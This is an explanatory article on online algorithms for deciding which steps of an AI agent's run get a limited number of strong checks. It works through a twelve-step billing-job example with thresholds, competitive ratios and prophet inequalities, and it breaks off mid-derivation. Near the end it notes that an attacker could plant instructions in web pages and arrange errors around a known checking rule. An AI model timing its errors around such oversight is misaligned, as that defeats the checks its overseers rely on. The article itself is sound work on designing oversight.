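# When Should an AI Agent's Work Be Checked? Online Algorithms for Spending a Limited Verification Budget

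## What has to be decided when an agent's checks are limited?

Allocating a verification budget means choosing which parts of an AI agent's work to check when it can't all be checked. An agent here is a program built around a large language model, and it works through a task in steps. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command; the computer carries it out; the model reads the result and proposes the next action. The sequence from the first action to the final answer is called a run, or trajectory. This kind of choice is much older than AI agents. Airlines face it when they sell seats to early customers without knowing who will ask later, and mathematicians studying such problems have proved limits on how well anyone can do without knowing what comes next.

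Suppose a coding agent has to fix a billing error in an online shop and then correct the customer records that the error damaged. The run takes twelve steps, and a senior engineer has agreed to check the work three times. These three checks are the budget. The engineer is the strong verifier, which judges a step more reliably but takes more resources to use. A stronger model or a full test could fill the same role. The operator is the person or program that decides when to call the engineer. Otherwise, the operator has only a weak score, a noisy number that takes few resources to produce and gives a rough indication at every step of whether that step is right. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division between weak and strong verification, and counts human inspection as strong.

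Existing systems already work this way. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposes. The agent carries out high-scoring actions immediately. If a score falls below a set level, the agent generates alternative actions and the verifier ranks them, which costs more. On the 500 software-repair tasks of the SWE-Bench Verified test, unchecked runs averaged about 46 steps with one agent model and 42 with another, and the best version of the system triggered the more expensive procedure on fewer than 4% of steps. The first agent's success rate rose from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost of no checking. When the agent instead compared alternatives at every step and judged them itself, the cost was 3.35 times the baseline and the success rate was 75.27%. The gain of 1.73 points is not much larger than the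 margin of 1.40 points reported for the unchecked agent, and the cost figures leave out the cost of running the small verifier. The cost result is firmer, since checking every step here cost much more than checking about one in thirty and did not raise the success rate further.

When the strong verifier is a person, their limited attention keeps the budget tight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per reviewer doubled. Reviewers ran out of capacity, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were bare approvals. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so those measures showed no damage from the thinner review.

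### What a check is worth

The value of a check is the expected loss that it averts:

value = (chance that the step is wrong) × (chance that the check leads to a repair) × (harm of leaving the error)

Suppose the agent is about to run a script on live customer records. The script has a 25% chance of being wrong, and an error would take 100 hours to clean up. If the script is wrong, the engineer's check has an 80% chance of leading to a repair, so the check is worth 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 hours. The agent's closing summary has a 20% chance of error, and an error there would take 10 hours to fix. If a check has a 50% chance of leading to a repair, checking the summary is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 hour.

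A weak score helps estimate only the first factor, and only if it can be read as a probability. For that, it must be calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the steps with a score of p are right. If an agent gets nine steps in ten right, a scorer that gives every step 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing quality sharpness, meaning that scores often fall near 0 or 1.

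The harm a wrong memory can cause depends on the action the agent takes, whatever the memory's confidence score. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address, sixty days old, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent should ship a packet of routine documents without confirming the address, but it should confirm the address before shipping a valuable item, even though the memory is the same in both cases.

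They also show why the middle factor belongs in the formula. Imagine an agent that will ship the parcel whatever the check turns up. A refuting answer raises the expected loss from shipping and a confirming answer lowers it, but the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the expected loss before the check. The check has cost money and averted nothing. It earns its price only where some answer would change what the agent does next. (The formula also leaves out any harm the check itself does. Zou and colleagues report that at some steps comparing alternatives can worsen the choice of action.)

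### Twelve steps and three looks

For the billing job, let the values of a look be these, in hours of clean-up averted:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a check | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |

At step 5 the agent rewrites the billing function, at step 8 it writes the script that will correct the records, and at step 11 it runs that script on the live data. Most other steps are reading and listing. The smallest non-zero value, v_min, is 1, and the largest, v_max, is 20.

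An operator who could see the whole row would look at steps 5, 8 and 11, for a total of 8 + 8 + 20 = 36. But at step 1 the operator sees only a 3 and doesn't know the values of the eleven steps to come. If every later step were worth 1, the operator should take the 3. In this run the operator should skip it, because a look used at step 1 is no longer available for step 5, 8 or 11. The operator has the same information in both cases, so no rule that decides from that information alone can be right in both. This makes the problem online in the computer science sense, meaning that each decision comes before the later input and a used look cannot be recovered. Looks left over after step 12 are worth nothing, so hoarding them doesn't help either.

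The hindsight optimum is 36, the best total someone could collect if they saw the whole run before choosing which steps to check. Two simple rules collect far less. Using all three checks right away, on steps 1 to 3, collects 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. Spacing them evenly, on steps 4, 8 and 12, collects 1 + 8 + 1 = 10.

We can state such a shortfall as a difference or as a ratio. The difference, called regret, is 29 for the first rule and 26 for the second. The ratio of the value collected to the hindsight optimum is 7/36 (about 0.19) for the first rule and 10/36 (about 0.28) for the second. These ratios describe one run, whereas a competitive ratio is a guarantee that holds for every possible input, including the worst. If every value lies between 1 and 20, looking at the first three steps always collects at least 3, and the hindsight optimum never exceeds 60. Three 1s followed by three 20s reach both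 limits, so the best guarantee for this rule is 1/20 of the optimum. Some authors write such a guarantee as a fraction (at least 1/20) and others as a factor (at most 20). Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020) use the factor in *The Best of Many Worlds*, where an algorithm is α-competitive if it secures at least 1/α of the hindsight optimum as the number of decisions grows large.

Regret and ratios suit different situations, and much depends on what exactly is scarce.

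### Four versions of the problem

The budget may be *a hard cap within one run*, such as three checks by the engineer. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies such a cap for agents that must keep querying outside systems, for instance to learn whether an inspection has passed. The goal is to maximise the expected quality of the work while keeping queries within the budget in every episode. In one setting the cap is 21 queries, about a tenth of what the agent would make if it queried everything relevant. A competitive ratio fits this kind of budget best, because one run is too short for early bad luck to average out and the operator wants a guarantee for this run whatever its steps turn out to hold. If past runs show which values to expect, the operator can accept a weaker guarantee, a fraction of the hindsight optimum on average.

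A cap on the average number of checks is looser than a fixed limit. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) limits the expected number of verifier calls in mathematical reasoning. An average of three allows nine checks on one run and none on two others, which doesn't help if the engineer leaves after the third check. An agent may also use far fewer calls than its cap allows. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a web-research agent up to 100 calls to each of two tools per question. The agent averaged about 14 searches and fewer than two page visits, so the cap didn't constrain it on most questions.

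Many runs can share one cap. If the engineer has, say, thirty hours a month to check all the company's agents, time spent on today's run is no longer available for later ones. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent problem for model calls, in which a developer with $100 a month chooses which model to call for each task and whether to retry after a failure. The exact charge is known only when a call ends, so one unusually long answer can use up the remaining money and stop service for every later task. Even a sensible trade-off between average cost and average quality does not control this risk.

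When there are many arrivals, regret is a more informative measure than a ratio. Balseiro and colleagues prove that if requests come independently from one unknown distribution, and the budget grows in proportion to their number, regret can be kept to growing only as the square root of that number. A stream a hundred times longer then has about ten times the regret, so the loss per request falls to about a tenth. If an adversary can choose the requests, regret can grow in proportion to the length of the stream, and the guarantee has to be a ratio again.

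*A price per check, with no cap.* Suppose the engineer will check any number of steps, at a price of 5 hours per check. If the steps do not affect one another, there is no budget to ration, and the operator should request a check wherever its value exceeds the price. In the billing run, that means checking steps 5, 8 and 11, which averts 36 hours of loss for 15 hours of checking. Any price between 3 and 8 hours selects the same three steps. An operator with a cap of three checks and no price per check could therefore have reached the hindsight optimum by acting as if each check had a price of 5 hours. This invented price is called a shadow price, an estimate of what one more unit of budget would be worth later. But nobody knows at step 1 that 5 hours is the right price for this run.

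Even the version with a real price requires some foresight when evidence builds up over the run, because waiting may settle a doubt without a check. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a hand-over rather than a check, in which a weaker model can pass its task to a stronger one partway through. Each further step has a cost, as does the hand-over, and a wrong final answer has a larger one. The natural guarantee is that the policy minimizes the expected total cost. This means doing as well as anyone could with the same evidence and correct probabilities, which is a lower standard than matching someone who already knows how the run ends.

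A company might set a target error rate, such as letting at most 10% of wrong steps through unchecked, and want to meet it with as few checks as possible. Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm that controls two such rates: the share of wrong steps that it accepts unchecked and the share of right steps that it rejects unchecked. Apart from a slack term, this control holds at every point in the stream, with no assumptions about the tasks, the language model or the weak score. However, the algorithm doesn't limit the number of strong checks, and an uninformative weak score can send most steps to the engineer. The guarantee also gives every wrong step the same weight, so a faulty summary counts as much as a script that corrupts live records.

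In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) extend this approach to a pool of weak verifiers and learn which one to consult. They also bound regret against the best fixed verifier in hindsight, which is easy to confuse with the hindsight optimum. This benchmark uses the single verifier that would have served best over the whole stream, rather than picking the best steps one by one. Low regret against it therefore does not show how close a rule comes to 36.

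### The run as a knapsack

The hard cap has a close relative in the online knapsack problem. Zeynali, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack and Set Cover*, state it as follows. Items arrive one at a time, each with a value and a weight. The decision-maker admits or rejects each item, knowing only the items so far and the decisions already taken. The aim is the largest total value whose total weight fits the knapsack's capacity. The words carry over to an agent run like this:

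| Knapsack term | In an agent run | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Item | a check that the operator could buy, on one step or one stretch of steps | a look at the new billing function |
| Arrival | the moment when the agent proposes the step | step 5, with steps 6 to 12 unseen |
| Value | the expected loss that the check averts | 8 hours |
| Weight | the cost of the check | one look |
| Capacity | the budget | three looks |

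Zeynali and colleagues note that no online algorithm has a bounded competitive ratio for the fully general problem, so they assume that value per unit of weight lies between two limits. When every check uses the same amount of the budget, those limits amount to v_min and v_max.

The mapping presupposes four conditions:

- The value is visible on arrival. In the prophet inequality, a standard problem about choosing from a sequence of random numbers, the decision-maker sees each number and then keeps or discards it at once, as *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) sets out for the case of several picks. For the billing job, this means that the operator sees the 8 at step 5, and not merely a weak score that hints at it.
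- Decisions do not affect arrivals. Di and colleagues secured this in one of their tests by fixing the timing of outside events beforehand, so that every policy met the same opportunities. In the billing job, steps 6 to 12 and their values would have to be the same whether or not the engineer looked at step 5.
- Values add up. Looking at the script when the agent writes it (8) and again when the agent runs it (20) must avert 28 hours of loss, however much the two looks overlap.
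- Decisions are final. Ma (2019), in *The Competitive Ratio of Threshold Policies for Online Unit-density Knapsack Problems*, has the decision-maker pack each item immediately or discard it for good. An operator who lets step 5 pass cannot go back to it at step 9.

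## What can be guaranteed when nothing is known about later steps?

If the operator of the billing job has no records of similar jobs, a guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence of later values. No rule can offer a useful guarantee if those values have no upper limit. *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems* (Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, 2007) shows why with an example in which the budget covers only one item. The first item is worth 1, and the next is worth either nothing or an enormous amount. An operator who takes the first item gets a negligible share of the optimum if the next one is enormous, and an operator who waits gets nothing if the next one is worthless.

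Choosing at random helps only in short runs. *Online Knapsack Problem under Expected Capacity Constraint* (2017) assumes an adversary who arranges n items in the worst order for the rule. With room for one item, even a randomised rule can guarantee no more than 1/n of the optimum, or one-twelfth for twelve steps. The limit is the same when spending only has to stay within budget on average.

The operator therefore needs to know limits on the values. If every check is worth between v_min and v_max, running checks until the budget is gone achieves a total value within a factor of v_max/v_min of the optimum, which is 20 in the billing job. Using a threshold that rises as the budget is spent can reduce that factor to about 4.

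### A threshold that rises with spending

Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose (2008), in a later paper with the same title, studied advertisers who bid for places beside search results on a fixed budget. Let z be the fraction of the budget already spent. Their rule is to buy an item if its value per unit of cost is at least

Ψ(z) = (e · v_max / v_min)^z · v_min / e

where e is about 2.718. The guarantee needs every item to cost far less than the whole budget, and every value per unit of cost to lie between v_min and v_max. The rule then comes within a factor of ln(v_max/v_min) + 1 of the hindsight optimum, and no online rule does better, even with randomisation.

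With v_min = 1 and v_max = 20, the factor is about 4.0. The threshold stays at or below v_min for the first quarter of the budget, so the operator buys every check worth anything during that stretch. After that it climbs exponentially, reaching v_max as the budget runs out. With three checks of equal cost, the billing run goes like this:

| Checks already used | z | Threshold | Next check bought |
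|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 | step 1, worth 3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.39 | step 3, worth 3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5.28 | step 5, worth 8 |

The operator collects 14 hours out of a possible 36. That is more than the 7 and 10 hours collected under the two simple rules, but the operator has no budget left to check step 11, which is worth 20 hours.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the operator finishes with a fraction Z of the budget B spent. The threshold never falls, so every step the operator turned down was worth less than Ψ(Z) per unit of cost. Someone with hindsight could therefore have gained at most B · Ψ(Z) by choosing those steps instead. (Steps that both would choose add the same amount to both totals, which only brings the ratio closer to 1.) Each purchase the operator made at spending level z was worth at least Ψ(z) per unit. When items are small, these purchases add up to at least B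 times the area under the threshold curve. If we keep the curve flat at v_min until it rises above that level, the area is

∫₀^Z Ψ(z) dz = Ψ(Z) / (ln(v_max/v_min) + 1)

Dividing B · Ψ(Z) by B times this area gives the factor. The exponential shape keeps the area a fixed share of the curve's height wherever the run stops, because the slope is always the same multiple of the height. If the run stops while the curve is still flat, the operator has made every check that has value and matched the optimum.

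The proof that no rule does better uses a family of runs with rising values. First come enough steps worth v_min to use up the whole budget. Then come enough slightly more valuable steps to use it up again, and so on up to v_max. The run may stop after any block. Suppose a rule always secures at least 1/α of the optimum. When values have reached v, the optimum is Bv, so the rule must already have collected Bv/α. Reaching that total at v_min takes a fraction 1/α of the budget, and keeping up as values rise from v to v + dv takes a further dv/(αv). The total cannot exceed the whole budget, so

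1/α + (1/α) · ln(v_max/v_min) ≤ 1

and α must be at least ln(v_max/v_min) + 1. Randomising doesn't get around this, because the same sum applies to average spending. Zhou and colleagues prove the randomised case by drawing the stopping point at random and bounding what any deterministic rule can collect on average.

### What changes with only one or three checks

The factor of 4.0 does not strictly apply to the billing job, because each check there uses a third of the budget. The operator's guaranteed total is then the sum of three thresholds, which is well below the area under the smooth curve in the proof. *Threshold Policies with Tight Guarantees for Online Selection with Convex Costs* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the worst case of any rising set of thresholds. For thresholds of 1, 1.39 and 5.28 (with the first raised to v_min, since no useful check is worth less),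 the factor is 7.8. The worst case occurs when steps worth 1, 1.39 and 5.28 hours are followed by three worth 20 hours each. The operator spends the whole budget on the first three steps and collects 7.67 hours, while the best possible total is 60.

Tan and colleagues also derive the best fixed thresholds for a whole number of units when the sequence may stop without warning. For three checks and a value ratio of 20, the thresholds are 1, 2.09 and 6.47, and they give a factor of 6.28. For a single check, the best factor is 20, no better than always checking the first step, because the operator has to check a first step worth 1 in case nothing else comes, and the next step may be worth 20.

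The operator can do much better if the end of the run is announced. The problem is then like selling one item when the seller must accept the last price if the item is still unsold. *Advice Complexity of the Online Search Problem* (2016) gives the best fixed rule, which is to accept the first price at or above √(v_min · v_max). In the billing job, that reservation price is √20, or about 4.47. If a step worth at least 4.47 comes, the operator collects at least that much and the optimum is at most 20. If none comes, the operator collects at least 1 from the last step and the optimum is below 4.47. In both cases, the optimum is at most about 4.47 times what the operator collects.

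Lorenz, Panagiotou and Steger (2009), in *Optimal Algorithms for k-Search with Application in Option Pricing*, extended this to k units, a problem known as k-search. As Lee, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Online Search with Predictions*, restate the result, the best factor α solves

(v_max/v_min − 1) / (α − 1) = (1 + α/k)^k

and the threshold for the i-th unit is v_min · [1 + (α − 1)(1 + α/k)^(i−1)]. For three checks this gives a factor of 3.18 and thresholds of 3.18, 5.48 and 10.23. In the billing run the operator would pass over both early 3s, buy checks at steps 5, 8 and 11, and collect the full 36 hours. The higher opening threshold is safe only because leftover checks can still go to the final steps.

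Another option is to randomise the thresholds. In *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity* (2025), Nekouyan, Sun and colleagues do this to restore the factor of ln(v_max/v_min) + 1 for any number of units, without any warning of the end. For three checks, the operator can draw one number R between 0 and 1 before the run and read the thresholds from the exponential curve at R/3, (1 + R)/3 and (2 + R)/3, using v_min wherever the curve falls below it. In the billing run this collects 14, 26 or 31 hours, depending on R, and about 24 hours on average.

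For a value ratio of 20, the guarantees compare as follows. Each number is a factor, so lower is better.

| What the operator has | 1 check | 3 checks | Very many small checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, no warning of the end | 20 | 6.28 | 4.0 |
| Random thresholds, no warning of the end (on average) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fixed thresholds, end announced | 4.47 | 3.18 | 2.5 |

The guarantee in the random row is an average over many draws, but an operator with one important run makes only one. Nekouyan and colleagues show that a simpler scheme, with a single random price for all units, can leave the seller with nothing. Their shared draw reduces the spread of outcomes but doesn't remove it. Random thresholds also lose their guarantee if an opponent learns them before choosing the input, as Chakrabarty and colleagues point out for a similar rule.

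### Worthless steps and wrong limits

Many steps in an agent run have a check value of zero. Listing the files in a folder, for example, may carry no risk. These steps don't weaken the rising threshold's guarantee, because skipping them loses no value, even compared with the best choices in hindsight. This is why v_min is the smallest *non-zero* value.

An announced end gives no advantage if the agent's run can finish with a series of steps that have zero value. In k-search, leftover units always sell for at least v_min, but leftover checks spent on worthless steps prevent no harm. The operator is then no better off than if the run had stopped without warning. The factor rises from 3.18 back to 6.28 for three checks, and from 4.47 back to 20 for one. An operator can rely on the lower factors only if they know that something worth checking will remain at the end, such as a final set of changes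 that the agent submits for approval.

Values just above zero cause a different problem, which is that they weaken the guarantee. If some checks are worth only 0.01 hours, the value ratio in the billing job becomes 2,000 and the factor for small checks rises to 8.6. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignore all values below a chosen level ε. The guarantee then uses ε in place of v_min, and the operator loses at most a further ε for each unit of budget. In the billing job, ignoring checks worth less than 1 hour would lose the operator at most a further 3 hours in total.

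An operator who is unsure how bad the worst error could be should set v_max high, because setting it too low is much worse than setting it too high. Suppose the budget covers many small checks and the true maximum is 20. An operator who assumes a maximum of 100 holds back more budget than necessary, and the factor rises from 4.0 to 5.6. If the operator assumes 20 but the true maximum is 100, a run of rising values can use up the budget by the time values reach 20, with an average of only 5 hours collected per unit. If steps worth 100 then arrive, the factor is 20.

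### What a forecast can buy

One correct yes-or-no answer about later steps improves the guarantee. With one check, an announced end and a value ratio of 20, the operator could ask whether any step will be worth at least 7.37. If so, the operator checks the first such step, and otherwise the first step worth at least 2.71. *Advice Complexity of the Online Search Problem* proves that one such answer lowers the factor from the square root of the value ratio to its cube root, here from 4.47 to 2.71, and that no rule can guarantee a lower factor with only one answer.

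A more practical forecast gives roughly the number of checks to expect at each value, but not their timing. Im, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Online Knapsack with Frequency Predictions*, assume that the decision-maker has a lower and an upper bound on the total size of the items at each value. For each value v, their algorithm, Sentinel, caps total spending on items worth v or less. It accepts an item only if that would exceed none of these caps. For small items, this achieves the best guarantee possible with the given bounds.

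They show with a small example why a threshold based only on total spending is no longer enough. Items are worth 1 or 2 per unit of size, and the items of each value could fill anywhere from none to two-thirds of the budget. If the threshold for refusing 1s is set below two-thirds of the budget, a run that begins with the 2s leaves a third of the budget unused, because the operator refuses all the 1s. If it is set higher, a run that begins with the 1s leaves too little room for the 2s. In both runs the operator collects 4/3, which is 4/5 of the optimum of 5/3.

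Sentinel instead accepts every 2 it has room for, but spends at most 4/7 of the budget on 1s. If only 1s come, it collects 4/7 out of a possible 2/3. If the 2s follow, it collects 4/7 + 2 × 3/7 = 10/7 out of a possible 5/3. Either way, it collects 6/7 of the optimum. The gain comes from tracking what the budget was spent on as well as how much is left.

When the predicted frequencies are exact, Sentinel matches the hindsight optimum. In the billing job, an operator who knew that two steps worth 8 and one worth 20 were coming would save all three checks for them, even without knowing when they would come. A slightly wrong forecast causes only a small loss. For larger errors, Im and colleagues suggest dividing the budget between Sentinel and the worst-case threshold. With half the budget on each and a value ratio of 20, the operator is guaranteed about one-eighth of the optimum, however bad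 the forecast is.

Lee and colleagues study a forecast of only the highest price. With three units and a value ratio of 20, the simplest split is to sell two units based on the forecast and the third by the square-root rule. By their formula, the factor is 1.35 if the forecast is right and 9.3 if it is as wrong as possible, compared with 3.18 without a forecast. They also design thresholds that achieve the best possible tradeoff between the two cases. This result suits trading better than checking, because a trader can sell several units at the peak price, but a second check of the same step is rarely worth as much as the first. For an operator with several checks, knowing how many dangerous steps to expect is more useful than knowing how dangerous the worst one will be.

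If several checkers have separate budgets, choosing who checks a step resembles online budgeted allocation, in which each arriving item goes to one of several bidders. Panigrahi and Zhang (October 2026) proved in *The Competitive Ratio of Online Budgeted Allocation is Strictly Smaller than 1-1/e* that no online rule for this problem, even a randomised one, can guarantee 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of the optimum, which researchers had conjectured was possible. The best known rule guarantees 0.504 of the optimum.

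### What a factor of 4 tells a designer

For the billing run, a factor of 4 would guarantee 9 of the 36 hours. Evenly spaced checks collected 10, so the factor is little help in predicting how a rule will do on a particular run. It is more useful as a guaranteed minimum for a run unlike any the operator has seen, and as a guide to using the budget. The operator should check freely at first, then raise the threshold for a check steeply. The factor grows slowly as the range of values widens, reaching only 7.9 when the largest value is 1,000 times the smallest, so a rough idea of the range is enough to start with.

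In tests on advertising auctions, the rising threshold did much better than its guarantee. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the worst-case bound guaranteed about 13% of the optimum and the rule earned around 40%. It also left $425 of a $1,000 budget unspent, because the threshold had risen too high for the later bids. Using knowledge of the remaining traffic to spend the leftover money almost doubled the profit. On real bidding data, the rule reached about 70% to 75% of the optimum, and 90% to 95% with that change. Zhou and colleagues tuned the lower limit separately for each test case, which inflates these figures. In *An Algorithm for Stochastic Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem and Keywords Bidding*, Zhou and Naroditskiy report about 99% on a real bidding dataset with a threshold drawn from historical data. An advertiser makes many small purchases, so an operator with three checks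 should not expect the same percentages. The tests suggest that the worst-case rule performs much worse than rules that use available information about later arrivals.

A worst-case adversary is a sensible model of an agent's mistakes in some respects but not others. The rising values in the hard input are realistic. In the billing job, the agent reads before it writes and writes before it touches live data, so the most harmful errors tend to come late. Nekouyan and colleagues likewise arranged the airline fares in their experiments from low to high, because travellers who book late tend to pay more.

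The worst-case stopping point is much less realistic, because the run ends just when the operator has saved too much, or continues with valuable steps just after the operator has spent too much. An agent's ordinary mistakes come from hard tasks and gaps in the model's ability, neither of which depends on how many checks remain, so assuming an adversary is too pessimistic for them. The assumption fits better when someone can arrange the errors around the checking rule, such as an attacker who plants instructions in web pages that the agent will read. The fixed thresholds of Zhou and colleagues keep their guarantee even against an opponent who reacts to every check, provided the operator still sees each check's true value.

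For ordinary mistakes, records of earlier runs can make the guarantee much less pessimistic. *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) shows that if the values are independent and the operator knows their distributions, an operator with three checks can secure at least 0.674 of the hindsight optimum on average.

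## What can be guaranteed when past runs show what to expect?

An operator with records of similar jobs can estimate how likely each value is at each step. In the simplest case, there is one check and the values are independent, meaning that the value at one step gives no information about the others. A single threshold then guarantees at least half of the hindsight optimum on average, however wide the range of values. Without records or a warning of the end, the best fixed rule for one check could fall short of the optimum by a factor of 20 in the billing job. Krengel and Sucheston proved the bound of one half in the 1970s. Mathematicians call it a prophet inequality because it compares the operator with a prophet who sees every value in advance.

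*Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg, 2019) lists two thresholds that achieve the bound: half the expected value of the best step, and the level that the best step exceeds in half of all runs.

The proof for the first threshold is short. Let M be the expected value of the best step, T = M/2 the threshold, and p the chance that at least one step reaches T. Arnosti and Ma (2021), in *Tight Guarantees for Static Threshold Policies in the Prophet Secretary Problem*, split what the operator collects into a price and a surplus, and the same split works here:

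- The price is T, which the operator collects whenever a step reaches the threshold. On average this gives pT.
- The surplus is whatever the checked step is worth above T. The operator arrives at any given step with the check unused with a chance of at least 1 − p. Because the values are independent, this chance is the same whatever that step is worth. The average surplus is therefore at least 1 − p times the sum of every step's expected excess over T. That sum is at least M − T, since it includes the excess of the best step.

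Together the operator collects at least pT + (1 − p)(M − T). With T = M/2 this equals M/2, whatever p is.

No rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's average, as Rubinstein and colleagues show with a two-step example. Suppose the operator has one check. Using it at step 1 is sure to save 1 hour, while using it at step 2 has a 1% chance of saving 100 hours and otherwise saves nothing. The operator must decide about step 1 before seeing step 2, and either choice saves 1 hour on average. The prophet takes the 100 hours when they are available and the 1 hour otherwise, which averages 1.99 hours. As the second value becomes rarer and larger, the operator's share of the prophet's average approaches one half.

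### Several checks, and checks that differ in cost

With more checks, a single bad choice matters less, so a rule can guarantee a larger share. A well-known bound by Alaei guarantees a share of 1 − 1/√(k+3) for k checks, which is 0.59 for three. Jiang and colleagues worked out the best possible share for every k, which is 0.615 for two checks, 0.674 for three and 0.789 for eight. Their benchmark is slightly stronger than the hindsight optimum, because it only has to stay within k checks on average. The best guarantee against the hindsight optimum itself may therefore be a little higher, but they show that for two checks it cannot exceed 0.627.

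The rule gives every step that deserves a check the same chance of getting one. Suppose the operator has one check and two steps, each with a one-half chance of deserving it. If the operator always checks step 1 when it deserves a check, the check is gone half the time before step 2. If the operator instead skips step 1 on one-third of the occasions when it deserves a check, each step gets a check two-thirds of the time it deserves one, which is the highest chance any rule can guarantee to both steps.

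Checks use different amounts of the budget. An automated test might take a minute, while a full review takes the engineer's whole afternoon. If the operator sees how much each check would use before deciding, the best guarantee against the same kind of benchmark is 1/(3 + e⁻²), or about 0.319. The best guarantee before Jiang and colleagues was 0.2. The share is lower than when all checks use the same amount because a valuable check late in the run may need the entire budget. To leave room for it, the operator has to leave the budget untouched in some fraction of runs and concentrate spending in the others. Under their rule, the operator is therefore most willing to check in runs where much of the budget is already spent and the check still fits. When all checks use the same amount, the operator is most willing to check in runs where little has been spent.

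The guarantee is weaker for an operator who learns a check's cost only after running it. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier result that no fixed share of the optimum can be guaranteed if one check can use up the whole budget without warning. If no check can use more than 1/k of the budget, where k is at least 2, the guaranteed share is 1 − 1/√k. For example, an operator could guarantee half of the optimum by ruling out any check that might use more than a quarter of the budget.

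Some operators face more than one limit, such as caps on money and on the engineer's hours. In *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming*, Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra (2026) prove a guarantee of 1/(K+1) for K limits if the operator can run part of a check. The guarantee is therefore one half for one limit and one third for two.

### The billing job with a history

Suppose records of past billing jobs show that a check is worth 1 hour with probability 0.5, 3 hours with probability 0.3, 8 hours with probability 0.15 and 20 hours with probability 0.05. These probabilities apply independently to each of the twelve steps. The operator sets a threshold of 8 hours for all three checks.

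On the run described earlier, the operator skips the 3s, checks steps 5, 8 and 11, and collects the full 36 hours. On a run that opens with three 8s and ends with three 20s, an operator with the same threshold uses all three checks by step 3 and collects 24 of a possible 60 hours, a share of 0.4. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of 0.674, which some rule can always reach with three checks. The guarantee compares the operator's average over many runs with the prophet's average over the same runs, and sets no minimum for any one run. If the odds are right and the steps are independent, a run with this opening and ending comes up about once in 2.4 million runs.

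For this history we can calculate the averages exactly:

| Rule for three checks | Average hours per run | Share of the hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions, such as steps 4, 8 and 12 | 10.8 | 0.41 |
| Worst-case thresholds, no warning of the end (1, 2.09, 6.47) | 19.2 | 0.72 |
| One threshold of 8 | 23.1 | 0.87 |
| Check the top share of steps | 23.9 | 0.90 |
| Worst-case thresholds, end announced (3.18, 5.48, 10.23) | 24.0 | 0.90 |
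| One threshold of 8, leftover checks on the last steps | 24.7 | 0.93 |
| Best online policy | 25.0 | 0.94 |
| Hindsight optimum | 26.6 | 1 |

The threshold of 8 does much better than its guarantee. Its main weakness is leaving checks unused, because on average only 2.4 of the twelve steps reach 8. Using the leftover checks on the last steps adds about 1.6 hours. The worst-case thresholds with an announced end use only the limits of 1 and 20, with no probabilities, and still beat the plain threshold. In this example, knowing when the run will end helps about as much as knowing the probabilities.

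*Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (Kong and Murthy, 2026) analyses the rule that checks a step if its value is in the top share of past values, where the share is the number of checks left divided by the number of steps left. With three checks left for twelve steps, the operator checks a step if its value is in the top quarter of the history. In the billing job, this means checking every 8 and 20, and a random one in six of the 3s. The share rises after each step that goes unchecked and falls after each check.

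For a known, finite list of values like this one, *Uniformly bounded regret in the multi-secretary problem* (2017) shows that a rule of this kind falls short of the hindsight optimum by a bounded amount, however long the run. Kong and Murthy find that it can do much worse if a few enormous values make up most of the total. Over long runs, its guaranteed share is then 0.750 with three checks, against 0.887 for the best online policy, though the difference almost disappears with fifty checks. An operator whose agent could delete a production database may well face such losses, so the simpler rule carries more risk there with only a few checks.

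A single threshold for several checks must be low enough that the checks get used, but high enough that they don't run out on less valuable steps. Arnosti and Ma cite the early COVID-19 vaccinations in New York, where strict eligibility rules led to discarded doses and looser ones led to a scramble for appointments. If all steps share one distribution, they recommend setting the threshold so that the number of steps that reach it equals, on average, the number of checks. With three checks, this guarantees 0.776 of the optimum, which is the most any single threshold can guarantee.

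### The best online policy

An operator who knows the distributions doesn't need to choose among such rules, because the best policy can be calculated by working backwards from the last step. Let V(t, j) be the average number of hours that the best policy collects from t remaining steps with j checks. It is zero if no steps or no checks remain. Suppose a step worth v arrives with t more steps to come. Checking it gives v + V(t, j−1), and skipping it gives V(t, j). The operator should take the larger of the two, so

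V(t+1, j) = average over v of max{ v + V(t, j−1), V(t, j) }

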